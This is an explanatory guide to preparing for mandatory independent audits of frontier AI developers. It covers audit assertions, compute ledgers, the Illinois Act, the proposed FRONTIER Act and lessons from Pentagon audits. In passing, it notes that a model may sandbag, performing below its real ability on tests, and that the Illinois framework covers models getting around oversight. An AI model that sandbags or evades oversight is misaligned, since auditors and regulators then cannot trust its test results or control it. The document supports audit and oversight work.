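# Preparing for mandatory audits of AI training compute and safety records

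## What a financial-style audit is and what it would check at an AI developer

In a mandatory AI audit, an independent outsider checks each year how a large AI developer manages the risks of its models. In 2026 Illinois enacted the first law requiring such audits, which start in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require them nationally. The rules concern the largest frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. No enacted law appears to require an audit of that operation count, but the count determines which companies the laws cover, so a developer has good reason to be able to prove it.

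The obvious model for auditing AI developers is the audit of company accounts. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (October 2026), the US advocacy group Transparency Coalition likens AI auditors to the big accounting firms, but adds that the work itself is technical and legal. Accountants have spent a long time working out how to test the claims companies make about their own business, and most, but not all, of their method carries over to AI.

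### How an audit of accounts works

In a financial audit, management prepares the accounts and is responsible for them, while the auditor only reports on them. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, publishes the *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) for audits of federal bodies. The manual includes a template letter that managers sign before the work begins, accepting responsibility for preparing the statements, keeping adequate records and running internal controls, which are procedures that prevent or catch errors in the ordinary course of work. They also promise the auditor unrestricted access to staff. The auditor then plans the audit, examines the controls, carries out tests and reports the results. If the controls work, the auditor can test fewer individual items, so good controls reduce the cost of the audit as well as the risk of error.

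Nobody can test "the accounts are right" in one go. The auditor therefore splits the statement into assertions, specific claims that can each fail in their own way. Take a manufacturer that reports $40 million of sales and $5 million of stock:

- **Existence or occurrence:** the stock is really in the warehouse, and the sales really happened.
- **Completeness:** no stock and no sale is missing from the books.
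- **Accuracy:** the amounts are correct.
- **Cut-off:** a sale made on 2 January does not appear in December's figures.
- **Classification:** nobody has entered a loan as a sale.

These definitions follow *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2020), a standard from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator. The standard also covers presentation, the requirement that descriptions be clear and relevant. Auditors may word the assertions differently as long as they cover the same points, so they can be adapted to AI.

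An auditor tests existence by picking an entry in the books and looking for the item it records. The test for completeness runs in the opposite direction. The auditor starts from the warehouse or the delivery notes and checks that each item is recorded in the books, because a sample drawn from the books, however large, will never reveal a sale that nobody recorded.

Each assertion needs evidence. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the body that oversees auditors of US listed companies, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company generally counts for more than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly counts for more than evidence obtained second hand. Collecting more weak evidence does not make up for its poor quality. Before relying on a report the company produced, the auditor must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls behind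 it. Methods include inspecting documents, asking staff, and reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that staff carried out, but asking staff is never enough on its own.

The auditor then judges whether any remaining errors are material, meaning large enough to change the decision of someone relying on the report. Four outcomes are possible. A clean opinion means the evidence was sufficient and no material error remains. A qualified opinion means the statements are sound "except for" a matter that is material but contained. An adverse opinion means errors are so widespread that readers should not rely on the statements. A disclaimer of opinion means the auditor could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The Pentagon has failed every department-wide financial audit since its first, for fiscal year 2018, because its records would not support a clean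 opinion.

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for audits of matters other than historical accounts, uses the same four outcomes, so they transfer easily to AI. For a developer, the most worrying outcome is probably the disclaimer, because an auditor can't confirm even excellent testing if nobody kept the logs.

A conclusion also comes with a level of assurance. An ordinary financial audit gives reasonable assurance, which GAO describes as high but not absolute. Fraud is harder to catch than honest error because the people involved may forge documents or override controls. Limited assurance rests on less work, typically with more questions to staff and fewer tests of controls, and the auditor concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. The IAASB does not accept a shortage of evidence as a reason to downgrade an engagement from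 reasonable to limited assurance partway through.

### What a developer would have to account for

Training a model means running data through it to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training run is one continuous job, or a linked series of jobs, that changes those parameters. During a run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file, identifies each checkpoint, because changing even one parameter would change the string. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, counted under a stated rule. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone build a weapon.

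A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. Compute has practical advantages as a legal trigger. It is a number that a developer can estimate before a run begins, from the chips and time it plans to use, whereas a model's capabilities become known only after someone has tested it competently. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold excludes universities and small companies.

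Compute is still only a proxy for danger, because better algorithms and data can get more capability out of the same number of operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by nearly fifty researchers, defines the frontier by capability instead, on the grounds that capability relates more directly to risk. It counts a general-purpose system as frontier if the system is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The proposal still calls for auditors to look at compute, because a company that can't account for its own computing may not fully understand what it is doing, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

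A compute ledger is a developer's single list of training runs, with the compute, dates, hardware and models for each. It is the part of an AI company that looks most like a set of accounts, and the assertions that auditors test in financial statements apply to it almost unchanged. The developer asserts that every run on the list took place, that the list omits no run, including failed and abandoned ones, that the totals are correct, that each run is in the right period, and that no training job is recorded as routine use of a finished model.

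Whether an error in a compute ledger is material depends partly on how close the training run is to a legal threshold. The IAASB tells auditors to consider, among other factors, whether a result departs from a threshold. Understating a run of 3 × 10^26 operations by 10% doesn't change the company's legal position. The same error on a run of 1.05 × 10^26 gives about 0.95 × 10^26, so a company covered by a law with a 10^26 threshold would appear to fall outside it.

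### Three meanings of "AI audit"

People use the phrase "AI audit" for at least three different jobs. A developer's frontier AI framework, the published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, might promise to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold.

An outside laboratory might ask the model its own biology questions. This kind of model testing produces a finding about one model under particular conditions, but it gives little evidence of whether the company keeps its promises.

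An auditor might instead check whether the company ran the promised test on every model and held back those above the threshold. This is a compliance audit, and it comes closest to what accountants do, because the auditor compares the company's records with the rules in its framework. Its weakness is that the developer wrote those rules, so a company with a very lax threshold can pass every year. A company with a harmless model can also fail because it skipped a step.

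Someone might instead judge adequacy, asking whether the threshold is set at the right level and whether a biology test is enough when the model can also write software for attacks on power grids. The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations to make such judgements about the largest developers.

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company. Their "frontier AI audit" includes both, with deep access to confidential information, and they grade audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels. They found that practice as of December 2025 fell far short of this. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and they concentrated on models, paying comparatively little attention to how the companies govern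 risk. A developer that has commissioned a lot of model testing may therefore be less ready for a compliance audit than it thinks.

### One safety claim, taken apart

A developer might publish the sentence "We tested the model before release and found no dangerous capability." An auditor would treat that sentence as several assertions.

| Assertion | What must be true | Evidence an auditor could seek |
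|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The tests took place | Time-stamped logs and the model's raw answers |
| Completeness | The developer has disclosed every test, including abandoned and alarming ones | The computing cluster's own job records, matched against the list of tests |
| Accuracy | The scores are correct | A fresh grading of sample answers; a rerun of some tests |
| Cut-off | Testing finished before release, with no further training in between | Dates of testing and release; hashes of the tested and the released checkpoint |
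| Classification | Results labelled "not dangerous" fall below a line the developer set beforehand | The dated threshold, and any exceptions to it |
| Presentation | A reader can tell how hard the testers looked | Time, tools and expertise available; whether safeguards were on or off |

"The model" is the hardest part to define. Matching hashes can show that the company released the checkpoint it tested, but a product also includes instructions, filters and connections to other tools, and changing any of these can change the risk even if the checkpoint stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but overlooks a riskier internal model. "Release" is also ambiguous, because staff may have used the model for months before any customer saw it, or selected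 partners may have had a preview.

The statement "found no dangerous capability" has the same negative form as a limited-assurance conclusion, and it means little until the reader knows how much searching was done. A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, which is called sandbagging, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for this. Accountants face a similar problem with people, and the PCAOB cautions that watching people carry out a procedure may change how they do it.

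A developer that expects an audit could word the claim so that an auditor can check nearly all of it: "Between 3 and 21 March we ran the 14 tests in the annex, with safeguards off, on the checkpoint we released on 2 April. No score reached the thresholds we published in January."

### Where the comparison with accounts holds and where it fails

The comparison with financial audits holds best for records and controls, because auditors know how to check past events, such as whether a test took place, who approved a release and how many operations a training run used. Brundage and colleagues also draw a lesson from finance, that independent professionals can review highly sensitive information under agreed rules. Banks and defence contractors are audited despite their secrets, so developers who say that theirs rule out an audit have to explain why their case is different.

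Financial audit methods are harder to apply to safety evidence because it has no common unit. An accountant can add the value of a warehouse to a bank balance because both are in dollars, and can compare errors in each with a single materiality figure. Compute can be measured in FLOP, but there is no way to add a score on a biology test to a weakness in the protection of the model's files. An auditor can still decide that an omission is material, but has to argue the point from its nature and consequences, and two competent auditors may well disagree.

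Accounts also have settled rules. US companies and federal bodies report under generally accepted accounting principles, which recognised boards maintain, so an auditor can check whether a figure follows them. The IAASB expects criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, so a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" would probably fail. According to the Transparency Coalition, the closest thing to a common standard in AI is the risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, which is voluntary.

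The IAASB tells practitioners to decline an engagement that lacks suitable criteria unless a law obliges them to take it, in which case the report may not cite the standard. If suitable criteria exist for one part of the subject, the auditor can report on that part alone and make clear that the conclusion covers nothing else. An auditor could give an opinion today on whether every model above the threshold went through the listed tests before release, but not on whether the company's models are safe.

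Safety findings also can't be combined the way a group of companies combines its subsidiaries' accounts, by adding them up and cancelling what they owe one another. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once a developer connects it to tools and lets it work unattended. Accounts also mostly describe a year that has ended, while the public wants to know what a model will do next. The IAASB expects less objective evidence about the future than about the past. Brundage and colleagues think some findings about AI systems could become misleading within days or weeks, which is a problem if reports are yearly.

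Financial auditing is also an imperfect model. Arthur Andersen signed off on the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001, and collapsed as a result. Brundage and colleagues point to the problems that arise when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean opinion as proof that there is no fraud, though auditors never promised that much. The gap would probably be wider in AI, because many readers would take a clean opinion on compliance to mean that a company's models were safe, when it would mean only that the company had followed its own framework.

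## Which laws require audits and what the auditor must report

Illinois is so far the only US state that makes AI developers hire an outside auditor. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, compares the Illinois law with those of California and New York and finds the requirement only in Illinois. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. It is now Public Act 104-0538, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers should check that they are working from the enacted text, because an earlier version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, is also online. The earlier version has the same audit clause but defines a developer differently.

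### Who has to comply in Illinois, and from when

Illinois counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification toward the 10^26 operations that make a company a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework and an audit, but smaller ones must still publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents.

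The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins, but it gets no grace period for the framework. Because the definition includes anyone who "initiates" training, a company with enough revenue may qualify on the day it launches its first run above 10^26, months before the run ends. If it launched on 1 March 2028, its audit duty would begin on 30 May. The Act doesn't set a deadline for the first audit report or specify the period it must cover.

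*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists registration with the state and the whistleblower rules as the duties that begin in 2027. But the law sets no later start date for transparency reports, quarterly risk summaries and incident reports, so a cautious developer would plan for those from 1 January 2027 too.

Under the May amendment, a company would not have counted as the frontier developer of a version that an unaffiliated person made from its model, and the person who modified it would have counted only if they met the definition themselves. The enacted Act omits both provisions, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can't be sure from the definitions whether the original developer's operations count towards its own total. It should probably get legal advice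 on this before 2028.

### What the Illinois audit covers

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and to send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

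**The audit does not cover the training compute total**, which matters only for deciding whether the law applies, and the developer doesn't have to publish it. An auditor will probably still ask about it, because the framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, and checking that requires a complete list of them. If the developer left a model off the list because its total came to 0.95 × 10^26 operations, the auditor may well want to see the calculation.

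Incident reports also fall outside the audit because they are in Section 15. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The auditor will still have to look at how the developer identifies and responds to these incidents, because the framework must describe that process.

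The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover. They include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the parameters) and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The developer must set the capability thresholds but can choose their level. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.

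### The auditor, the report and the penalties

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

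The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has named senior people to implement the requirements and given them real authority;
- the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for conflicts of interest, and any conflicts;
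- the method, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", or specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and give the same answer to the first item. Developers would benefit from specifying the level of assurance in the contract.

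Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. It may redact trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. But any unredacted report that officials hold is exempt from freedom of information requests under the Act, so its drafters apparently expected officials to receive some.

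Illinois law requires the developer to keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", and information it redacts from its other publications for 5 years. It sets no retention period for the supporting evidence, such as evaluation logs, job records and release approvals, but keeping that evidence for at least as long as the report is good practice.

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include making a misleading statement and failing to have the audit done, publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, but the signed report shows the Attorney General what to investigate. Private citizens can't sue under the Act. Developing, deploying or operating a frontier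 model in Illinois without a current registration costs $1,000 a day.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Besides the national audit, the bill would create a more demanding review for the largest companies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, including training, security and evaluation. A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that has spent $1.5 billion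 on AI would need an audit under the bill but not in Illinois. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over the three years would need one in Illinois but not under the bill. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Most of the bill's audit clause copies Illinois, including the contents of the report, the 30-day publication deadline and the retention period. The bill's audit is narrower because it checks only whether the developer complied with its own framework, while the Illinois audit also checks whether the framework addresses the required topics and whether the developer published its transparency reports. The bill gives the auditor wider access, to staff and systems as well as documents. The framework and the first audit would both be due one year after enactment, so the first auditor could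 have almost no history of compliance to test.

For that review, very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether they are enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send its response to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. If later information undermined the IVO's findings, the IVO would have to file a supplementary report within seven days. The developer and the IVO would both have to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years, whereas the Illinois retention rule covers only the audit report.

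Breaches of the audit and assessment duties would cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, third-party audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The ban has no delayed start, but the federal audit would begin a year after enactment, so the Illinois audit could lapse before the federal one existed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants audits for all frontier developers, raised this problem in a statement published by Capitol Releases. It called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready and to clarify some auditing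 provisions.

The bill is not law and will probably change. LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July, and it has gone no further in its introduced form. Trahan is now rewriting it. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead alone. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

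Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. At a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If the Illinois Act survives alongside a federal law, the state agency can accept compliance with the federal rules instead, provided they require substantially equivalent audits.

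### Other states, the EU and company proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but not a yearly audit. Both use the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue line as Illinois. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the Illinois, California and New York laws amount to a de facto national standard because the developers operate in all three states. A separate New York bill on independent verification has not become law. Virginia's SB 384 is law and concerns IVOs, but DLA Piper notes that it instructs state officials and imposes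 no requirements on developers.

The EU's AI Act relies on inspection by the regulator and doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to hire an annual auditor. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The Act comes closer than any US law to checking the compute total itself, because providers must record the compute used for training in technical documentation that the Commission can demand. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure, is presumed to pose systemic risk. A provider from outside the EU generally needs a representative there who keeps the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the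 market.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and its measures include safety assessments by internal and external auditors. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

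### Duties, dates and records

The last column of this table is partly inference, because most of these laws and bills name a document or a result, and a developer has to work out which records would show compliance.

| Duty | Date | Legal status | Record it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know which models exceed 10^26 operations | From the start of a run | Decides coverage under US state laws; no audit of the total | Compute ledger, including runs just below the line |
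| Register with Illinois and renew yearly | 1 January 2027 | Law | Filed statements, owners and contacts |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | 1 January 2027 | Law (Illinois) | Log of concerns, monthly replies and quarterly reports to directors |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027, on the Act's wording | Law (Illinois) | Incident log showing when staff first learned the facts |
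| Publish a transparency report with each new model | 1 January 2027, on the Act's wording | Law (Illinois) | Test results behind each summary, matched to the released checkpoint |
| Publish and follow a framework | 1 January 2028 | Law (Illinois) | Dated versions, reasons for changes, proof of each promised step |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying | Law (Illinois) | Contract, conflict checks, list of material supplied, evidence that controls worked |
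| Publish the audit summary and redacted report | 30 days after receipt | Law (Illinois) | Unredacted report and the reason for each redaction |
| Document training compute for the Commission | In force; inspections since 2 August 2026 | Law (EU) | Compute total, method and supporting data |
| Annual federal compliance audit | One year after enactment | Proposed | Much as for Illinois, plus access to staff and systems |
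| IVO assessment at least every six months | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets its licence | Proposed, very large developers only | Reasons for thresholds, corrective actions, supporting material for five years |
| Internal and external safety auditors | September 2026 accord | Voluntary | Scope and findings of each review |

### Is it enough to check a developer against its own framework?

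The Illinois penalties may worsen the main weakness of a compliance audit, which is that developers write their own rules. A company pays up to $1 million for breaking its framework and nothing for having a weak one, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise as little as the ten topics allow. An auditor can catch a company that promised to hold back any model scoring above 40% on a biology test and then released one that scored 45%, but would find it much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider biological risk carefully". Mandatory audits could therefore make frameworks vaguer.

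Supporters of compliance audits can reply that developers must publish their frameworks and publicly explain any material change within 30 days, so a company can't quietly move a threshold from 40% to 60%. They can also say that an auditor needs something definite to measure against. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, told the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That is a fair point about audits generally, but it is a much stronger objection to reviewing whether a framework is adequate.

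The FRONTIER Act would address the problem of self-written rules by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework and by also requiring IVO review for the very largest companies. The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This seems very hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, so two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same model. An IVO would generally lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, which should encourage caution. But the bill would shield it from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, so losing its licence would be the main penalty it faced.

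OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who directs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A paper Bogen co-wrote warns that the industry could capture its reviewers and that the rules could become "regulatory moats" protecting the leading companies.

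Neither a compliance auditor nor an IVO could stop a release. The Illinois Act gives nobody the power to do so on safety grounds, and an annual report may arrive long after the model is in use. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing but generally couldn't go to court until a final order was issued. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. Anthropic's leaked draft would instead require the government to show a court that the risk was imminent before suspending a model.

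The case for letting an official act before a court does is that the court may be too slow when a dangerous model is already running. But the official could use the power to punish a disfavoured company, or could be wrong, and 45 days offline would be very expensive. To limit these risks, the FRONTIER Act requires written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and a decision within 30 days on any request for a hearing. Whether these safeguards are enough depends a lot on how much one trusts the Secretary.

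A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release. Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His position conflicts with the executive order Trump signed in June, which sets up voluntary government access to new models and rules out mandatory licensing.

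A developer can prepare for an adequacy review without knowing which side will win. When it sets a threshold, it can record why it chose that level, which alternatives it rejected and who disagreed. The note might take an afternoon, and an IVO would almost certainly ask for it. Reasons reconstructed two years later will be much less convincing.

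## What public-sector audits teach about preparing

AI developers now face a first independent audit by a date set in law, using records that nobody designed for an auditor. Government departments have already been through this. The US Department of Defense is the best-documented case and the least successful. Asif Khan, who directs financial management work at the GAO, told a House subcommittee in *DOD Financial Management* (2026) that, of the 24 large federal agencies that must have their accounts audited, it is the only one that has never had a clean opinion. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so both names appear on its documents.

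The Pentagon's auditors failed to reach a conclusion mostly because the evidence didn't exist or nobody could find it in time. Much of the Pentagon's trouble comes from its size, since it spends more than $1 trillion a year and holds assets in dozens of countries, but a company with a few thousand staff could easily have the same problem with evidence.

### Thirty years of deadlines

*DoW Financial Statement Audit*, a page from the Department of War's inspector general, traces the duty to prepare financial statements to a 1990 law. A 1994 law required audited statements from fiscal year 1996, but the department's books were not ready to be audited for the next two decades. In 2005 the department set up a directorate to prepare them. In the defence act for fiscal year 2010, Congress required the statements to be ready for audit by 30 September 2017.

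The first full audit covered fiscal year 2018. Auditors examined 24 parts of the department separately and gave six clean opinions, two qualified opinions and 16 disclaimers. The department as a whole also got a disclaimer. The auditors wrote 2,595 findings and identified 20 material weaknesses, which are control failures serious enough that a material error could go unnoticed. According to Khan, many of those problems remain.

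The number of material weaknesses fell from 28 to 26 in fiscal year 2025, but this count is a poor measure of progress. The department fixed one weakness and merged another with others on the list. The count can also rise just because auditors look harder.

The Pentagon failed its ninth consecutive audit on 16 November 2026. It had 149 financial management systems, some running on 50-year-old code, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). Jules Hurst, the department's chief financial officer, told Reuters that 14 of its 25 separately audited units had passed, up from 11. But UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, summarising the trade publication Breaking Defense, reports that 12 passed.

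The department's own release, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), fits the lower figure. It lists one new clean opinion, on a health care fund for retirees, which raises the total from 11 the previous year to 12. The department expects better opinions on four more units in February 2027, two of them in classified reports. Hurst may have reached 14 by adding the two unclassified ones. The claim that clean opinions cover 56% of assets also depends on opinions that auditors have not yet issued.

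Congress now requires a clean opinion on the whole department by 31 December 2028.

### The department's readiness method

Before the first audit, units followed a Department of Defense manual, the *FIAR Guidance* (2017), short for Financial Improvement and Audit Readiness. No law requires AI developers to follow it, but its five phases are a sensible order of work for any organisation facing a first audit. The last column of this table applies each phase to a compute ledger, the list of training runs.

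| Phase | What a Pentagon unit did | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Traced each figure back to the processes and systems behind it, tested the controls and checked that supporting documents existed | List every system that records training jobs, then try to find the logs for some old runs |
| Corrective action | Planned, paid for and carried out fixes, then tested again | Stop the automatic deletion of job logs and confirm a month later that they are still there |
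| Assertion | Managers declared the area ready and supplied a package of evidence | A named executive signs that the ledger has been complete since a stated date |
| Validation | Reviewers outside the unit checked the declaration, and the unit fixed what they found | Someone outside the training team picks jobs from the cluster and looks for them in the ledger |
| Audit | An independent auditor examined the full statements | The auditor required by Illinois law starts work |

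For each type of balance, the guidance lists the main risks, the objectives that controls should meet and the "key supporting documents" an auditor will want. For a payment to a supplier, the documents would typically be the order, proof of delivery and the invoice, and the matching control is that someone compares all three before the money goes out. It is useful to list both controls and documents because a company can have a good approval procedure but lose the approvals, or keep every approval but find that people signed them without reading them.

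The department did the work in four overlapping waves. It started with budget information and its most important equipment, because managers already used those records to run the department, and left full statements for the last wave. Staff who depend on a record every day notice when it is wrong, so an AI developer would do better to build its ledger on the cluster's billing data than on a new form that researchers fill in for the compliance team.

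The guidance also has a separate method for service providers, the shared offices that handle payroll or payments for other units. A unit could not be ready for an audit unless the office paying its bills was ready too. A developer that rents its computing depends on its provider in much the same way.

The 2017 edition defines readiness as having the capabilities to let an auditor carry out "a full financial statement audit that results in actionable feedback". This is a low bar, since a unit can be ready and still fail the audit. The argument for it is that audits are useful even when the result is bad. Khan gives the example of the tax service, whose 2012 audit led it to update its records of who had died. By October 2024 it had locked about 57 million dead taxpayers' accounts to prevent fraudulent returns.

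The main argument against auditing early is cost. The Pentagon's audits take more than 1,500 auditors a year, and it has received the same overall result nine times. Auditing early probably made sense for the department, because decades of preparing without an audit had achieved little. An AI developer in Illinois has less reason to use its first official audit as a learning exercise, since the public and the Attorney General will see the redacted report. It can get the same feedback privately from a mock audit in 2027.

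### Declaring readiness too early

The method's weak point was that units declared their own readiness. In 2011 the GAO reviewed two areas that their units had declared ready for audit, the Navy's civilian pay and the Air Force's military equipment, and found that neither was ready. The units had not done enough of the testing that the guidance called for, and their own results did not support the declarations they had signed.

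The Marine Corps had made the same mistake. In September 2008 it declared that its statement of budgetary resources, which shows the money it received and what happened to it, was ready for audit. The GAO reported in *Marine Corps Statement of Budgetary Resources Audit Results and Lessons Learned* (2011) that the audit for fiscal year 2010 ended in a disclaimer because the Corps could not produce the right documents in time. In some cases the office that made the payments had kept only selected pages, such as the cover sheet of a payment voucher, without the order, invoice or delivery record behind it.

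A developer can check for this problem in an afternoon by choosing one safety test from a year ago and asking for the questions, the model's raw answers, the grading and the hash of the checkpoint. If staff can produce only a slide with the final score, the developer has not kept the evidence behind it. The developer should also time the search, because an auditor may ask for a hundred such files in a few weeks, and the people who ran the tests may have left.

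The Marine Corps' next failure was harder to spot. In December 2013 the inspector general gave it a clean opinion on a simpler schedule covering the fiscal year 2012 budget, making it the first military service to reach that point. The inspector general withdrew the opinion in March 2015, after Marine Corps transactions turned up in suspense accounts, where the department puts payments it can't yet match to an owner. The GAO found that the auditors had not done enough to establish that the list of transactions they tested was complete.

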